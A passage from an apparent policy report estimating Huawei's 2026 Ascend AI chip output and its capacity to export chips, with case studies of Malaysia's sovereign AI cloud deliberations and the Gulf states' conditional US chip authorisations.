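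Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful for 2026 because it is newer and accounts for each source of memory separately. It includes 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, the faster 950 model, which does need HBM. The total of 1.5 million chips matches the number that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

To add up different models, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A 910C has 79% of the H100's rated speed and a 950 has 51%, so Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 equal about 23 million. About 43% of Huawei's total comes from chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, so the total will be hard to repeat.

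Even this estimate may be too high, because Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has since described a slower start for the 950. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports Xu as saying that the 950PR was on the market but only in small volumes. Large systems built from the 950DT were still in testing, and he expected volume supply around the end of the year or early in 2027.

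If all the 950DTs are delayed until 2027, Epoch AI's total falls to about 1.2 million chips, or 720,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei also makes only half the planned 950PRs, the total falls to about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would then make no more chips in 2026 than it did in 2025.

In September 2026 Huawei said that it had deployed more than 1,000 910C "supernodes", its name for groups of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each holds 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 910Cs, and Huawei has sold others in smaller servers. This makes the lowest estimates for 2025 look doubtful. But some of these chips date from 2026, so we can't tell whether the 2025 figure was closer to 400,000 or 800,000.

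### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 780 at 16 bits | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 at 8 bits, 2,000 at 4 bits | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits, 2,000 at 4 bits | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 at 16 bits, 1,979 at 8 bits | about 3.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 8.0 |
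| Nvidia Rubin | about 35,000 at 4 bits | 22.0 |

The B300 and Rubin make up most of what Nvidia sells in 2026. Huawei's 950 is about a seventh as fast as the B300 and half as fast as the H100, which is four years older than the 950. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, matters as much as arithmetic speed for many buyers. When a chatbot reads a user's prompt, the work is mostly arithmetic. It then writes its answer piece by piece, and for each piece it has to read the model's parameters from memory again. Huawei designed the 950PR for the reading stage and the 950DT for writing and for training. A ministry that bought only 950PRs could process long documents reasonably well but would get answers slowly. The 950DT has about as much bandwidth as an H100, but Huawei has far fewer 950DTs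 than 950PRs.

For a long time, people usually summarised the gap by saying that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, a figure that McGuire attributes to DeepSeek's researchers. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, because both chips are ageing and performance depends so much on software that no single ratio holds for long. SemiAnalysis has since measured the same Nvidia rack producing 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, as Epoch AI notes.

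DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. It plans to run its finished models on Ascend, however. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) likewise reports that Chinese chips cannot fully replace the H200.

Ascend's software is improving. Huawei built the 950 to support the programming style of Nvidia's CUDA, which should make existing code easier to move. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published components that let developers write for Nvidia and Ascend chips through the same interface, according to 虎嗅网. These changes reduce the work of switching, but engineers still have to tune and test each model. Foreign buyers benefit from the problems Chinese developers have already solved.

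Ascend prices are rising, which makes it harder for the chips to make up for weak performance by being cheap. Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which gave the two chips equal memory bandwidth per dollar. In September, according to 虎嗅网, Reuters reported quotes for the 950DT above 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000), up 20% to 50% in two months. At that price, the B300 gives nearly twice the bandwidth and six times the speed per dollar. Final prices may differ from these quotes, and Huawei or the Chinese state could subsidise an export deal.

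### Larger clusters and their electricity

To make up for weaker chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects its 910Cs across 16 racks so that any chip can reach any other at full speed. The system can perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180,000 trillion for one rack of Nvidia GB200s, which competed with it in 2025.

Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as the Nvidia rack. Its power draw is usually quoted as about 560 kilowatts, against about 145 for the Nvidia rack, so it uses almost four times the power for 1.7 times the speed. Nvidia says that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the generation before it, so the gap is growing. The gap matters less where power is cheap and plentiful than where data centres wait years for a grid connection.

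Moving data between chips uses some of the power. For its next large system, the Atlas 960, Huawei replaced 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 of a new type and says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as a whole CloudMatrix uses. The system's Ascend 960DT chips are due in the first quarter of 2027 and the cheaper 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

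Larger systems are also harder to use well. The Atlas 950 SuperPod has too many chips for Huawei to connect every pair at full speed, so Huawei groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024. Chips in the same rack exchange data quickly, but traffic between pods shares connections that can become congested. The design suits models with many "experts", sections that each handle part of the work and can sit on separate chips, but it works badly if the software sends too much data across the system. Huawei has not published measurements of the system's performance under such loads.

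Few foreign buyers could use a machine as large as a SuperPod, and Huawei cannot build many. Each one would use more than 0.5% of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

### Chinese demand comes first

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward its launch dates but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. A few days later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had shelved its global rollout.

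"Shelves" somewhat overstates what Xu said. He told reporters that Ascend was far from meeting demand in China and that Huawei had no plan for now to expand fully overseas. He also acknowledged deliveries to a limited number of customers abroad, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The Straits Times reported that month that Huawei was still exploring markets that included Malaysia and Egypt. In November, Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers abroad, which lets it sell computing without shipping chips.

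Huawei has customers inside China for every Ascend chip it makes. Xu believes that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia there, though he gave no figures. The 910C had sold out by August, according to Liang. The 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install would equal half of Epoch AI's estimate for 950DT production in 2026. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September that China's advanced chip production could not keep up with demand, although it was enough for the phones Huawei currently plans to ship.

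Nvidia has left most of China's AI chip market to Huawei. It sold some H200s there under the new American licences, but they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Both governments contributed to the low sales. By the time Washington allowed them, Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report.

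Pressure on supply grew in December 2026. Reuters (2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. The companies had rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, which the American rule of November restricts.

### Do tighter US limits leave fewer chips for export?

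It seems the November rule will reduce Ascend exports. Chinese companies that lose some of their access to Nvidia chips would order Ascends instead, leaving Huawei fewer to export. The quantities make this plausible. On paper, replacing 100,000 rented H200s would take about 200,000 Ascend 950s, or 13% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Because an Ascend takes about eight months to make, Huawei could do little to raise output before the second half of 2027.

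The effect may not be large. Huawei already had more Chinese orders than it could fill, so extra orders may mainly lengthen the queue. It chooses to export a few chips despite this unmet demand, perhaps to win a reference customer or to please Beijing, and those motives remain when the queue gets longer. Some of the redirected money will also go to other suppliers. Iluvatar CoreX, for example, doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, according to a Reuters report that 虎嗅网 cites.

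The rule could even lead Chinese companies to send some Ascends abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba have users in Southeast Asia and may still want computing nearby. If they can no longer rent Nvidia chips there, they could use Ascends instead, though BIS's guidance makes that legally risky. These chips would count as exports but would do little for the host country's own AI programme.

Over several years the effect may reverse, since higher prices and guaranteed orders give Huawei and CXMT money and reasons to expand. McGuire argues that selling American chips to China would help it build data centres abroad, because Huawei can't make enough chips to supply both China and foreign buyers. On that view, the United States can limit Chinese exports by keeping China short of chips. The argument is sound for 2027, when memory limits what Huawei can make, but weaker for 2030, when revenue from the shortage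 may have paid for new factories.

### Who would decide to send chips abroad

Beijing wants Chinese companies to stop depending on American hardware, and it also wants influence over AI infrastructure abroad. These aims conflict while chips are scarce. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for faster construction of data centres and computing capacity around the world and for support to developing countries, but it does not commit China to supplying any particular number of chips.

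The Chinese government would probably have the final say over a large export, although Huawei formally chooses its customers. Officials have already influenced which accelerators Chinese companies buy, and Huawei depends on SMIC, which has large state shareholders. It is less clear which part of the government would decide. Economic planners would probably favour sending the chips to DeepSeek or Alibaba, while diplomats might see more value in supplying a data centre in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur.

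Beijing could approve several showcase clusters a year, because a cluster of a few thousand chips would take almost no computing away from Chinese developers. But exporting a fifth of Huawei's output would leave less computing for the companies that China relies on to compete with American AI laboratories. Beijing has little reason to do that for a commercial sale, though it might for a close strategic partner.

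### Calculation: exportable computing in 2026

This hypothetical calculation shows what Huawei could supply to third countries if it exported 1%, 5% or 20% of its output. It uses Epoch AI's 2026 figures of 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia sales equivalent to 23 million H100s. It assumes that Huawei exports the same share of each model.

Nvidia's sales outside China and the United States are harder to establish. Its revenue by country is a poor guide because a customer may pay in one country and install the chips in another. The table therefore assumes that third countries receive 10% of Nvidia's computing power (2.3 million H100-equivalents) in the low case and 25% (5.75 million) in the higher case.

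| Share of output exported | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's sales, low case | Compared with Nvidia's sales, higher case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 8,800 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 75,000 | 44,000 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 300,000 | 176,000 | 7.7% | 3.1% |

If Huawei makes only 530,000 H100-equivalents, the lower output figure, exporting 20% of its output would mean 106,000 H100-equivalents, or between 1.8% and 4.6% of Nvidia's sales to third countries. Huawei's statements about Chinese customers suggest that actual exports in 2026 are closer to 1% than 5%.

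A single American deal can provide more computing power than exports on this scale. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 GB300 chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the chips Huawei made in China that year. On his median estimate, that is equivalent to about 200,000 910Cs, or 158,000 H100s. Huawei would have to export nearly a fifth of its 2026 output to match the deal.

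So Huawei cannot currently supply a group of countries with most of their AI computing, but it can supply particular customers. The 15,000 chips in the 1% row would fill 39 systems the size of the CloudMatrix, which is plenty for several governments that want to run chatbots and translation tools on their own premises.

Supply will probably stay tight for some years. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, however, it estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Exporting 5% of that would give third countries 600,000 to 900,000 a year, about as much as Huawei makes in total today.

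## Malaysia: an announcement withdrawn in 2025 and a new plan in 2026

Malaysia has twice seemed about to become the first country outside China to run a national AI system on Ascend chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced such a system, but her office withdrew her remarks about Huawei a day later. In September 2026 the government was considering a larger purchase. It does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

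### The announcement of May 2025

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS published its guidance, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching launched Malaysia's "Strategic AI Infrastructure". Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reports that she said in prepared remarks that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026 and that DeepSeek would provide one of its models. She did not specify which Ascend chip she meant.

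Private companies were behind the project. TrendForce's *Malaysia Unveils Region’s First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure, Reportedly Powered by Huawei’s Ascend* (2025) identifies the operator as Skyvast Cloud, a local firm that planned to install the 3,000 chips with Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing company. The system started with one server holding eight Ascend chips, so the full plan would have needed 375 such servers. The chips and the language model were Chinese, though Teo said Malaysia now developed and managed everything locally, from servers to AI agents.

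Teo's office gave no reason for withdrawing the remarks. American pressure probably played a part. The BIS guidance was less than a week old, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had publicly cited the speech as an argument for selling more American chips abroad. But Teo may also have promised more than the rest of the government had agreed to. The trade ministry said the project was a private initiative and not part of any intergovernmental agreement or national technology programme, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). The ministry added that any government AI infrastructure would have to pass legal, operational and reputational checks.

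The ministry also said that Malaysia was committed to following applicable export control laws and that it had a "sovereign right" to set its own policies. It did not rule out buying Ascend chips later.

The government was more involved in the project than the ministry suggested. A deputy minister had launched it, and the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, noted reports that the Prime Minister's Office and the communications ministry would be among its early users. Malaysia's digital minister had attended a ceremony at which Skyvast and Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary exchanged a memorandum of understanding, TechNode Global reports. The two companies agreed to promote cloud infrastructure built on Ascend processors, according to News Hub Asia's *Huawei Malaysia forms AI collaborations with local players*, though such a memorandum doesn't commit anyone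 to buying chips.

Lim reports that Huawei told Fortune it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. This is hard to reconcile with the eight-chip server, unless Skyvast borrowed it or got it through an intermediary such as Leadyo.

*Huawei Wants More AI Chip Customers In The Middle East, Southeast Asia* (Law, 2025) reported that the status of the 3,000-chip plan was unknown by July 2025. There is no public evidence that Skyvast installed the chips. If they had been 910Cs, they would have been equivalent to about 2,400 H100s, enough to run chatbots for a civil service but far too few to train a frontier model.

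### A data-centre industry built on American chips

Malaysia has more to lose from a dispute with the United States than most countries where Huawei seeks customers, because it hosts so much American computing. Google and Microsoft each announced $2 billion data-centre plans there in May 2024, according to the news site Domino Theory. Amazon followed with a $6.2 billion plan and Oracle with a $6.5 billion one. Oracle's plan includes a cluster of up to 131,000 Nvidia chips, over 40 times as many accelerators as Skyvast planned to install.

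Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts their value at 123.5 billion ringgit across 86 projects. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with around 38 billion each. Many of the data centres' customers are Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips.

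The United States has long suspected that some chips sent to Malaysia end up in China. In March 2025 Trade Minister Zafrul Aziz said that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). He set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten regulation of data centres.

Malaysia now also requires a permit to export advanced AI chips. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2026) lists the measure as "non-automatic licensing", meaning officials can refuse an application. The measure's legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls the export, transhipment, transit and brokering of arms and other sensitive goods. AI chips are not on the Act's list of strategic items, so Malaysia covers them through a provision for unlisted items that someone might use in a restricted activity. Malaysia justifies the measure partly under the WTO's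 security exception.

The permit helps the United States track Nvidia chips but has little effect on purchases of Huawei chips. It applies to chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, so it does not stop Telekom Malaysia from importing Ascends for domestic use.

Its main value to Malaysia is probably as evidence of good faith. In an October 2025 letter to the US Commerce Secretary, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) called Malaysia a high-risk transhipment point but credited Malaysian officials with strengthening their controls to keep their access to advanced American chips. Malaysia would put some of this credit at risk by buying from Huawei.

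### The 2026 sovereign AI programme

Malaysia's 2026 budget, announced in October 2025, included a Sovereign AI Cloud. "Sovereign AI" means running AI on infrastructure under a government's legal and physical control. Telekom Malaysia, the state-owned operator, welcomed the plan, according to The Vibes' *TM applauds Govt’s commitment to digital infrastructure and economic reform* (2025), and later won a public tender to run the cloud's core infrastructure.

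On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei hardware for the programme, which has a budget of 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). The story, which The Business Times ran as *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the government was "seriously evaluating" the 910C but the number of chips was unclear. If Malaysia bought them, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones.

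*Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody had signed a contract. The Prime Minister's Office, the digital ministry and Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. One person familiar with the government's discussions said the government regarded the decision as purely commercial. No Malaysian official has publicly confirmed the plan, perhaps because officials learned from 2025, when a public speech gave Washington something specific to attack.

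Malaysia was considering the older 910C because Huawei was making few of the newer 950s. The legal drawback is that BIS named the 910C in its guidance, so a buyer could hardly claim not to know about the warning. The 910C was also hard to get because it had sold out in China by August. Huawei would probably have to take the chips from Chinese customers or set some aside for export.

If the programme spends half its budget on accelerators and the rest on buildings, networking, software and staff, it could buy about 7,000 to 12,000 chips at $20,000 to $35,000 each, the price range given earlier for the 950DT. The 910C's export price is not public, so the real number could be well outside this range. But an order of that size would take only 2–3% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so Huawei could fill it if Beijing approved.

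The 910C's inefficient use of electricity would not be much of an obstacle nationally either. If each chip drew about 1.5 kilowatts, as in the CloudMatrix, the whole order would draw 10 to 18 megawatts. Malaysia's data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to the trade minister.

### Washington's objections and the trade agreement

American officials objected mainly on security grounds. *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026) reports that they argued untrusted suppliers are dangerous when a system handles sensitive intelligence. The programme is meant to hold government, military and intelligence data, so the Americans may worry about secrets they share with Malaysia as well as about Huawei's sales.

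Officials from Malaysia's National Security Council planned to discuss these concerns in Washington later in September. The government was also considering another tender, in which Nvidia and its American rival AMD could compete.

The US State Department also invoked the trade agreement that the two countries concluded in 2025, according to Stan. How much the agreement helps Washington depends on what Malaysia promised in it. A general promise to respect US export controls might prevent Malaysia from buying Huawei's chips, since BIS maintains that the 910C is subject to those controls, but a promise only to stop the smuggling of American chips would not. The State Department seems to think the agreement includes the broader promise, since it cited the agreement in a dispute about Huawei.

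The day after Bloomberg's report, Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Malaysia had announced no decision on a supplier. That still appears to be true in early December. The government has not publicly described the outcome of the Washington talks, and there is no sign that it has opened the second tender. American pressure, Huawei's shortage of chips, or both may have delayed the decision.

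### What Malaysia agreed to in November 2026

In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on advanced chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries. On 18 November Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data-centre operators in Malaysia should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He called the chips strategic assets and said the rules would give investors clear direction. Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify how licensing and services to third parties would work, then inform all 117 approved data-centre projects.

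Johari was talking about American chips and did not mention Huawei. His other remarks that day were about whether tenants had re-exported chips and about the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer that the United States suspects of helping to evade its controls. Megaspeed denies this.

The phrase "US AI chip rules" could literally cover Ascend chips, though, because BIS regards the 910C as subject to the EAR. A Malaysian data centre that followed BIS's view would have to refuse the chip. Johari's statement settles the Huawei question only if Malaysia accepts that view, and nothing he said suggests that it does.

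Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim came closer to addressing the point in an interview published on 24 November and quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). He said that if the United States tells an American company that it cannot export to China, Malaysia will observe the condition "because that is the agreement you have with your company", but that this would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese companies. His reasoning suggests that Malaysia could accept Huawei chips, which come with no such agreement. Anwar did not mention Ascend, however, so this is a guess about how he would decide.

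Malaysia has gone somewhat further than Anwar's principle requires. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. One of the three, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the state of Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services.

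The ministry applied the instruction only to the seven entities, which suggests that it wants to stop the diversion of American chips without adopting the whole US Entity List. If it applied the instruction to every company on the list, Malaysian data centres could not host Huawei's cloud service either.

Malaysia is also considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could give the government a better record of where American and Chinese accelerators are.

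### What Malaysia could lose

The Huawei programme is small compared with the business it could endanger. Its 2 billion ringgit is 1.6% of the data-centre and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in nine months. The November rule gives Washington an easy way to retaliate, because many shipments of Nvidia chips to Malaysia now need a licence. BIS could delay or refuse the licences without formally punishing anyone for buying Ascends.

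A broad cut-off is not very likely because it would hurt American companies as well as Malaysia. Oracle, Microsoft and others have committed billions of dollars there, and the November rule largely exempts them. Telekom Malaysia is a more plausible target. It already sells access to Nvidia chips in its own data centres, according to Developing Telecoms' *Telekom Malaysia launches sovereign GPUaaS offering*, and it would need American permission to buy more. If BIS treated the company as having breached GP10, that business and the company's wider access to American technology could be at risk.

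Banks could react before the US government did. In mid-November, banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The deals stalled because of concern about smuggling investigations and possible new American controls, not because of Huawei, but they show how quickly lenders respond to American legal risk. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects without a clear way to comply with US rules could struggle to get funding. Unlike a state programme, private data centres cannot draw on the government budget.

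### What Malaysia could gain

The main reason reported for the programme is control over data. Anwar has expressed concern about the US Cloud Act, which lets American courts order US technology companies to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. This is a good reason for a government not to keep military files with Amazon or Microsoft.

The Cloud Act is a much weaker reason to choose Huawei over Nvidia, because it applies to companies that hold or control the data. If Telekom Malaysia bought Nvidia chips and ran them in its own buildings, Nvidia would not ordinarily hold any of the government's files. Malaysia could therefore avoid most of the Cloud Act problem by using American chips with a Malaysian operator, as Telekom Malaysia's existing service does.

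Buying from Huawei would let Malaysia expand the programme without relying on Washington each time. This became more valuable after the November rule, under which Telekom Malaysia may need a licence for Nvidia chips that an American competitor can bring in without one. But Malaysia would depend on Huawei for repairs, software and replacements, and Huawei has put Chinese customers first. Using both suppliers would limit the damage if either government cut off supplies, but Malaysia would have to maintain two sets of software.

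Price may be another reason for Malaysia's interest. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) points to steep Huawei discounts during a global memory shortage. Stan instead attributes that interest to data. Rising Ascend prices in China also make a large discount less likely, unless Huawei or the Chinese government is willing to subsidize a showcase customer.

Telekom Malaysia also has a practical reason to choose Huawei. It already uses Huawei equipment in its cloud network, as Kannan notes, so its engineers know the supplier. They would still have to learn to run Ascend chips, since the company's current AI service uses Nvidia chips.

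### Is the Huawei option a bargaining move?

Malaysia may be using Huawei's offer to get better terms from the United States. The report appeared shortly before Malaysian officials were due in Washington, and the government was considering a tender that would let Nvidia and AMD back in. By then the United States was preparing packages of hardware and financing for developing countries that might otherwise buy from China. A country that had already rejected Huawei would be less likely to get a generous package.

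Malaysia has also kept open the option of working with other partners. In July 2026 its cyber security agency and communications regulator signed a memorandum on sovereign AI with the American company IBM, according to IBM (2026). In his November interview Anwar said that foreign investors who want the government's help in protecting supply chains should pay for it: "We are getting smart as a business". He was not discussing Huawei, but the remark is consistent with the government expecting something in return for cooperation.

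Still, the evidence that Malaysia was bargaining is circumstantial. The sources were anonymous, so we don't know whether the government wanted the story published. An official who opposed the purchase could have leaked it to provoke American objections. The programme also existed for nearly a year before Bloomberg's report, with its own budget and operator, so Malaysia did not invent it to pressure Washington.

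If Malaysia was bargaining for easier access to American chips, it had little public success by December. BIS included Malaysia in the November licence requirement despite the Huawei talks, apparently because it was more worried about diversion to China. Malaysia may have won financing or private assurances that neither government has disclosed.

The two motives are compatible, because a threat to buy from Huawei works only if Malaysia might do it. The next tender would be better evidence of Malaysia's motives than ministers' speeches. If Malaysia invites American bids and drops Huawei after getting a better price or faster licences, the offer was probably useful mainly as leverage. If it buys a modest Ascend cluster and keeps expanding its Nvidia capacity, it is more likely trying to avoid depending on one supplier.

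## The Gulf states: Huawei's offers and conditional American supply

In 2025 Huawei also tried to sell Ascend chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, but it appears to have sold none. Both countries were waiting for far larger shipments of American chips. To get those chips, their leading AI companies promised to avoid Huawei equipment. Both countries still buy Chinese technology for many other purposes.

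### Huawei's offers in mid-2025

Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand by July 2025, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives. The number of 910B chips on offer was in the low thousands. Huawei kept the newer 910C for Chinese companies because supply was limited, but offered foreign customers remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 in China.

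The Emirati organisations Huawei approached, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, showed no interest. Saudi Arabia seemed more open. One person described talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government body, as advanced. SDAIA's spokesperson declined to comment. The state of the talks in Thailand was unclear.

Huawei's offers were tiny compared with the Gulf states' deals for American chips. A 910B is about a third as fast as Nvidia's H100, so an order of 3,000 would have equalled about 1,000 H100s. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had recently struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips, to arrive over several years.

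None of the prospective buyers has publicly explained why it did not buy, but the American deals are probably the main reason. The Gulf states had needed US licences for advanced AI chips since 2023, and by July 2025 Washington had not yet approved the shipments. Buying a chip that BIS had named in its May guidance would have put those licences at risk for very little computing power. A state-backed Saudi AI fund had already said it would divest from China if the United States asked. Thailand did not yet need licences for Nvidia chips, so it had less to lose, but BIS was drafting a rule to require them.

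As of early December 2026, no Ascend sale to any of the three countries has become public. Huawei is still seeking sales in Saudi Arabia. It promoted its Atlas SuperPod at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, according to the Telecoms Chamber's *Huawei Reaffirms Saudi Arabia Commitment With Full-Stack AI Push at LEAP 2026*. The Saudi communications minister also discussed wider cooperation on AI and cloud computing with a Huawei executive in Shenzhen, according to the ministry's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Neither event is evidence of a purchase, but Huawei's Eric Xu has acknowledged deliveries to a few customers abroad, some of whom could be in the Gulf.

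The offers may have had more effect in Washington. According to Bloomberg, some Trump administration officials wanted to approve the Gulf deals quickly, before Huawei could win customers and later ship them larger volumes. Others thought that an offer of a few thousand older chips meant the United States could take its time and insist on stronger security conditions. Washington approved the first sales to the Gulf companies four months later. It's hard to tell how much Huawei's offers contributed to that decision, because the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington at the time and the administration had its own reasons to want the sales.

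### The authorisations of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42, an AI firm backed by the Abu Dhabi state, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Reuters reported that this many chips would cost roughly $1 billion. 35,000 GB300s have more than a hundred times the computing power of 3,000 Huawei 910Bs.

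Even so, 35,000 chips cover only a small part of what the two companies plan to build. G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for OpenAI, according to its statement *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, published by AAP. If each GB300 needs about two kilowatts, as in Nvidia's previous generation of racks, 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the cluster's capacity. G42 and its partners would therefore need Washington's approval again, which gave them a strong reason to keep to the conditions.

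American hardware has since arrived in Saudi Arabia. By the end of August 2026, Humain was using AMD's MI355X accelerators to serve customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI, according to The American Bazaar.

The Commerce Department published very little about the conditions. Some of what is known comes from the companies.

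| Subject | What is public |
|---|---|
| Chinese hardware | The Commerce Department's statement does not mention it. G42 had promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain's chief executive says the company guaranteed not to buy Huawei equipment. |
| Chinese users | The Commerce Department's statement does not mention them. The November 2026 rule on remote access now covers them. |
| Security | Both companies must meet "rigorous" requirements, which the department did not describe. G42 says it will run the chips under its own compliance framework. |
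| Reporting | Both companies have reporting duties, which the department did not describe. BIS monitors compliance on an ongoing basis. |

Humain has made the clearest promise about Chinese hardware. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in an interview that the promise was among the guarantees the company had given American officials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). "In our case, I will never do that," he said of buying from Huawei. The Commerce Department has not confirmed that the promise is a formal condition of the licence.

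The promise also covers only Humain. SDAIA, which had discussed buying 910Bs, is a separate organisation and could still buy them without breaking it. Washington might well count such a purchase against Humain's next application for chips, but no published condition requires this.

In a statement carried by TradeArabia, G42 said its compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, has approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Outsiders cannot tell from this how G42 checks who is using its chips or what it must report. The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent. They would be a more useful precedent if other governments could read the terms.

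### How G42 gave up Chinese equipment

G42 began removing Chinese equipment about two years before it received this authorisation. It had used Huawei hardware and invested in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. G42's promise to divest from Huawei cleared the way for that deal, according to a Bloomberg article republished by The Edge Singapore.

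G42 had to give up its Chinese equipment before it got American chips, and its own authorisation came 19 months after Microsoft's investment. A company with a comparable Chinese supplier might have refused such terms, but Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia's chips in the quantities G42 wanted, and it could not offer access to American partners and customers. Fear of prosecution over Ascend chips does not explain G42's decision, because BIS issued its guidance more than a year later.

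G42's case is good evidence that withholding chips can change a buyer's behaviour when the buyer has no real alternative. It is weaker evidence that the change is complete, because no inspection of G42's data centres has been made public. Outsiders have to rely on the company's word and on Washington's later willingness to supply it. G42 could also return to Huawei, though it would risk losing its American chips.

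### The UAE's move to a preferred export group

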